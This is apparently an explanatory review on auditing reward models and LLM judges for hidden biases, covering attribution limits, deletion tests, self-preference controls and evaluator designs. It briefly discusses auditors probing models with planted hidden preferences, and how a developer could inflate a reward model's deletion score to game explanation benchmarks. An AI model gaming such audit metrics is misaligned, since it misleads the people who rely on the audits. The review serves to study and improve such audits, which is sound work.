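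*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tests an audit in which a language model proposes possible biases and refines them. The audit recovered known biases and also found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing or invented content. Recovering the known biases makes the new findings more credible, but it doesn't show how often the audit reports a bias that isn't there.

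False alarms can be common. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an automated auditor questioned language models that had been given hidden preferences, such as a liking for owls. In about a quarter of the sessions, it reported a bias towards nuclear energy that nobody had planted. Extra tools can help or hurt. *How to train your model organism* (2026) scores such auditors from 1 to 5 on how well they identify a planted bias. A tool that reads tokens out of the model's internal activations raised the score from 3.44 to 4.44 for one model with a race bias. For a model with an age bias, another tool, steering, lowered it from at least 3.00 to 1.00.

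A good audit must therefore be able to return "nothing found". *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten cues that correlate with the labels in MNLI, a large entailment dataset, such as the word "never", which is associated with contradiction. A language model edited each cue out while keeping the meaning. By this test, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, although both had trained on the same data. On film-review sentiment, the test found no cue that the model used. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched a reward-model benchmark for cues, but there they examined only correlations in the data.

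### What attribution scores leave open

Planted shortcuts show how often a method succeeds in particular cases. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies to a whole class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. These methods compare the input $x$ with a baseline $\mu$, such as a blank input or a sample of training data, and have two properties:

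- They are complete, meaning that the attributions $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

- They are linear, meaning that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes within some range around its current value. The theorem requires that the feature can vary over that range and somewhat beyond it, and that the baseline includes values outside the range. It also requires that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. Neural networks generally are. Under these conditions, any test that uses only the attributions satisfies

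$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1,$$

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, specificity is the chance of reporting none when it is absent, and both are for the worst case among the possible models. A coin toss achieves a total of exactly 1.

An evaluator that scores responses only by length might give 0.80 to a 200-word response and 0.30 to an empty one, which serves as the baseline. Completeness then fixes the attribution to length at 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. One such evaluator might give 0.80 to every response between 180 and 220 words, so padding gains nothing in that range. Another's scores might rise steadily from 0.70 to 0.90 over the same range. Both get an attribution of 0.50, so a developer can't tell from it which one rewards padding.

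The deletion effect has the same weakness because it also compares the input with a distant alternative. The theorem doesn't formally cover the deletion effect, since the effects of deleting separate parts may not add up to the total.

A worst-case theorem could be irrelevant to the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could be used to predict if small changes to a feature would raise the output, and if those changes would affect it much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. SHAP's partial success with the bird photographs is compatible with this, because the task there was to locate a planted artefact, and the training data left the models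 little else to use.

Several approaches escape the theorem. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. Gradients answer correctly when the change in question is small enough. The most general escape is to make the change and run the model again. If the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, then $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

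$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five trials give a 92% chance of detecting the effect of one feature. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 trials for a chance above 90%. Changing 16 people to 12 and rescoring the solution is a direct trial of this kind, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the result covers only the changes that the auditor tried.

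*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. In that case, two models can be equally accurate while relying on different features. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it isn't stable, and calling the features tied leaves the ranking incomplete. This matters less to an auditor with one fixed evaluator.

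### Raising a removal score without changing the predictions

Researchers often grade an attribution method by how much the model's output changes when the words it highlights are deleted, a score called comprehensiveness. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that this score can rise sharply while the model's predictions and the highlighted words stay the same on ordinary inputs. The score for attention weights rose from 0.18 to 0.89 on film reviews, and the score for integrated gradients rose from 0.03 to 0.73 on a set of yes-or-no questions. Even the score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65 on the film reviews, above the best unmodified method's 0.38.

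A text with its key words missing rarely looks like an ordinary text, so a model can learn to respond differently to it. A developer could use this to inflate a reward model's deletion effect, by training the model to give low scores whenever the question is blank. A team could also inflate the effect by accident, by keeping whichever training run had the largest one.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of an edit and the model was trained on inputs edited in that way. Such training doesn't rule out inflated scores, though. Hsia and colleagues also inflated a second set of scores, which come from a separate model trained on randomly masked text. In that case, the highlighted words could give away the predicted label.

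### A judge that seems to prefer itself

A missing control can also create an apparent dependence. Several studies have found that judges favour their own answers, which suggests that a verdict depends on who wrote the answer. Some of these studies looked only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than the other answer, because voting for itself is then a mistake. But a judge that can't answer a question may also be bad at grading answers to it. If it chose at random, it would vote for its own worse answer half the time without any preference for itself.

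Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent, then asked the judge to vote again. Subtracting the second result from the first leaves the part that depends on authorship. The table gives examples in percentage points.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | After subtracting the control |
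|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Competition mathematics | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Everyday requests | 39.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Reading comprehension | 30.0 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 pairs, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and the results of about half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant. But on the multiple-choice questions, seven of 11 judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers, and the effects were largest in the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models.

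The figure for GPT-4 shows that the control is imperfect. GPT-4 may have been harsher on its own summaries, but the replacement summaries could also have been better, since the matching required only that both lose to the same opponent. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their replacements had similar overall win rates, with a correlation of 0.85, and that two stricter ways of matching gave consistent results.

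A raw deletion effect has the same problem as the uncorrected votes, because its implicit baseline is zero. The auditor needs to know how much the score would change for an evaluator that doesn't use the question.

### Two evaluators for testing a deletion audit

An auditor can find out by training two evaluators from the same base model, one that has to use the question and one that can't. Both train on ordinary solutions labelled for correctness, together with many sets of four examples like this one:

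| Question | Solution ending in 6 | Solution ending in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Beth shares the cookies among 16 people | Correct | Wrong |
| Beth shares the cookies among 8 people | Wrong | Correct |

Half of the pairings containing any given question or solution are correct, so neither the question nor the solution alone predicts the label. The coin tosses in the bird experiment served the same purpose, but here the labels remain true. An evaluator that scores well above 50% on new sets of four must be combining the question with the solution.

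For the other evaluator, a program replaces every question with one fixed sentence, such as "Here is a mathematics problem," but leaves an empty question field empty. The program stays in place after training, so the content of the question can't affect the score, although a blank field still can. If the program removed the field altogether, deleting the question could never change the score, and the test couldn't show whether the deletion method falsely reports reliance on the question's content.

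Before an audit, the auditor should check that the evaluators behave as intended. On new sets of four, the first should be close to 100% accurate and the second close to 50%, as in the check by Bastings and colleagues. Both should also detect arithmetic errors in ordinary solutions, because a broken evaluator makes a poor control. A sound audit should then return these results.

| Audit | Evaluator that needs the question | Evaluator that never receives it |
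|---|---|---|
| Delete the question | Correct pairs fall and wrong pairs rise | No change |
| Subtract the deletion effect of a wrong solution from that of a right one | Large difference | Near zero |
| Swap in the milk problem | Correct pairs fall | No change |
| Change 16 people to 8 | The solution ending in 6 falls and the one ending in 12 rises | No change |
| Reword the question | Little change | No change |
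| Retrain both without questions | About 50% on new sets of four | About 50% on new sets of four |
| Plant an arithmetic error in a step | Score falls | Score falls |
| Patch activations from the original question into the run with a changed one | Recovers part of the swap effect | No swap effect to recover |

For the second evaluator, the program guarantees a swap effect of exactly zero. Deletion may still have an effect, which would be a reaction to the blank. The auditor has to report correct and wrong pairs separately, because their changes have opposite signs and could average to zero. Retraining without questions gives the same result in both columns because it tests only the data.

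One pair of evaluators could give the expected result by luck, so the auditor should train perhaps ten pairs with different random seeds. If in all ten pairs the average size of the deletion effect is larger for the evaluator that needs the question, the audit can detect reliance this strong. If it is larger in only five, the audit does no better than chance. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) uses a similar comparison for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. It measures how much accuracy each model loses when a wrong option carries a suspected giveaway, and counts the loss as evidence of a shortcut only if it is larger in the model trained with the giveaway.

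Real evaluators may use the question much less than the first evaluator does. To find the weakest dependence the audit can detect, the auditor can blend the two evaluators' scores. If changing 16 people to 8 lowers the first evaluator's score by 0.90, the same change lowers a blend with one-tenth of its weight on that evaluator by exactly 0.09. If rewording the question moves the blended score just as much, the audit can't detect reliance that weak.

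An evaluator could also pass the sets of four by matching numbers, so the auditor should add sets where only the task changes, like the earlier question about giving away 16 cookies. The base model should come from the same family as the deployed evaluator, because the gradient method that worked almost perfectly on BERT often found only about half the planted tokens in the LSTM.
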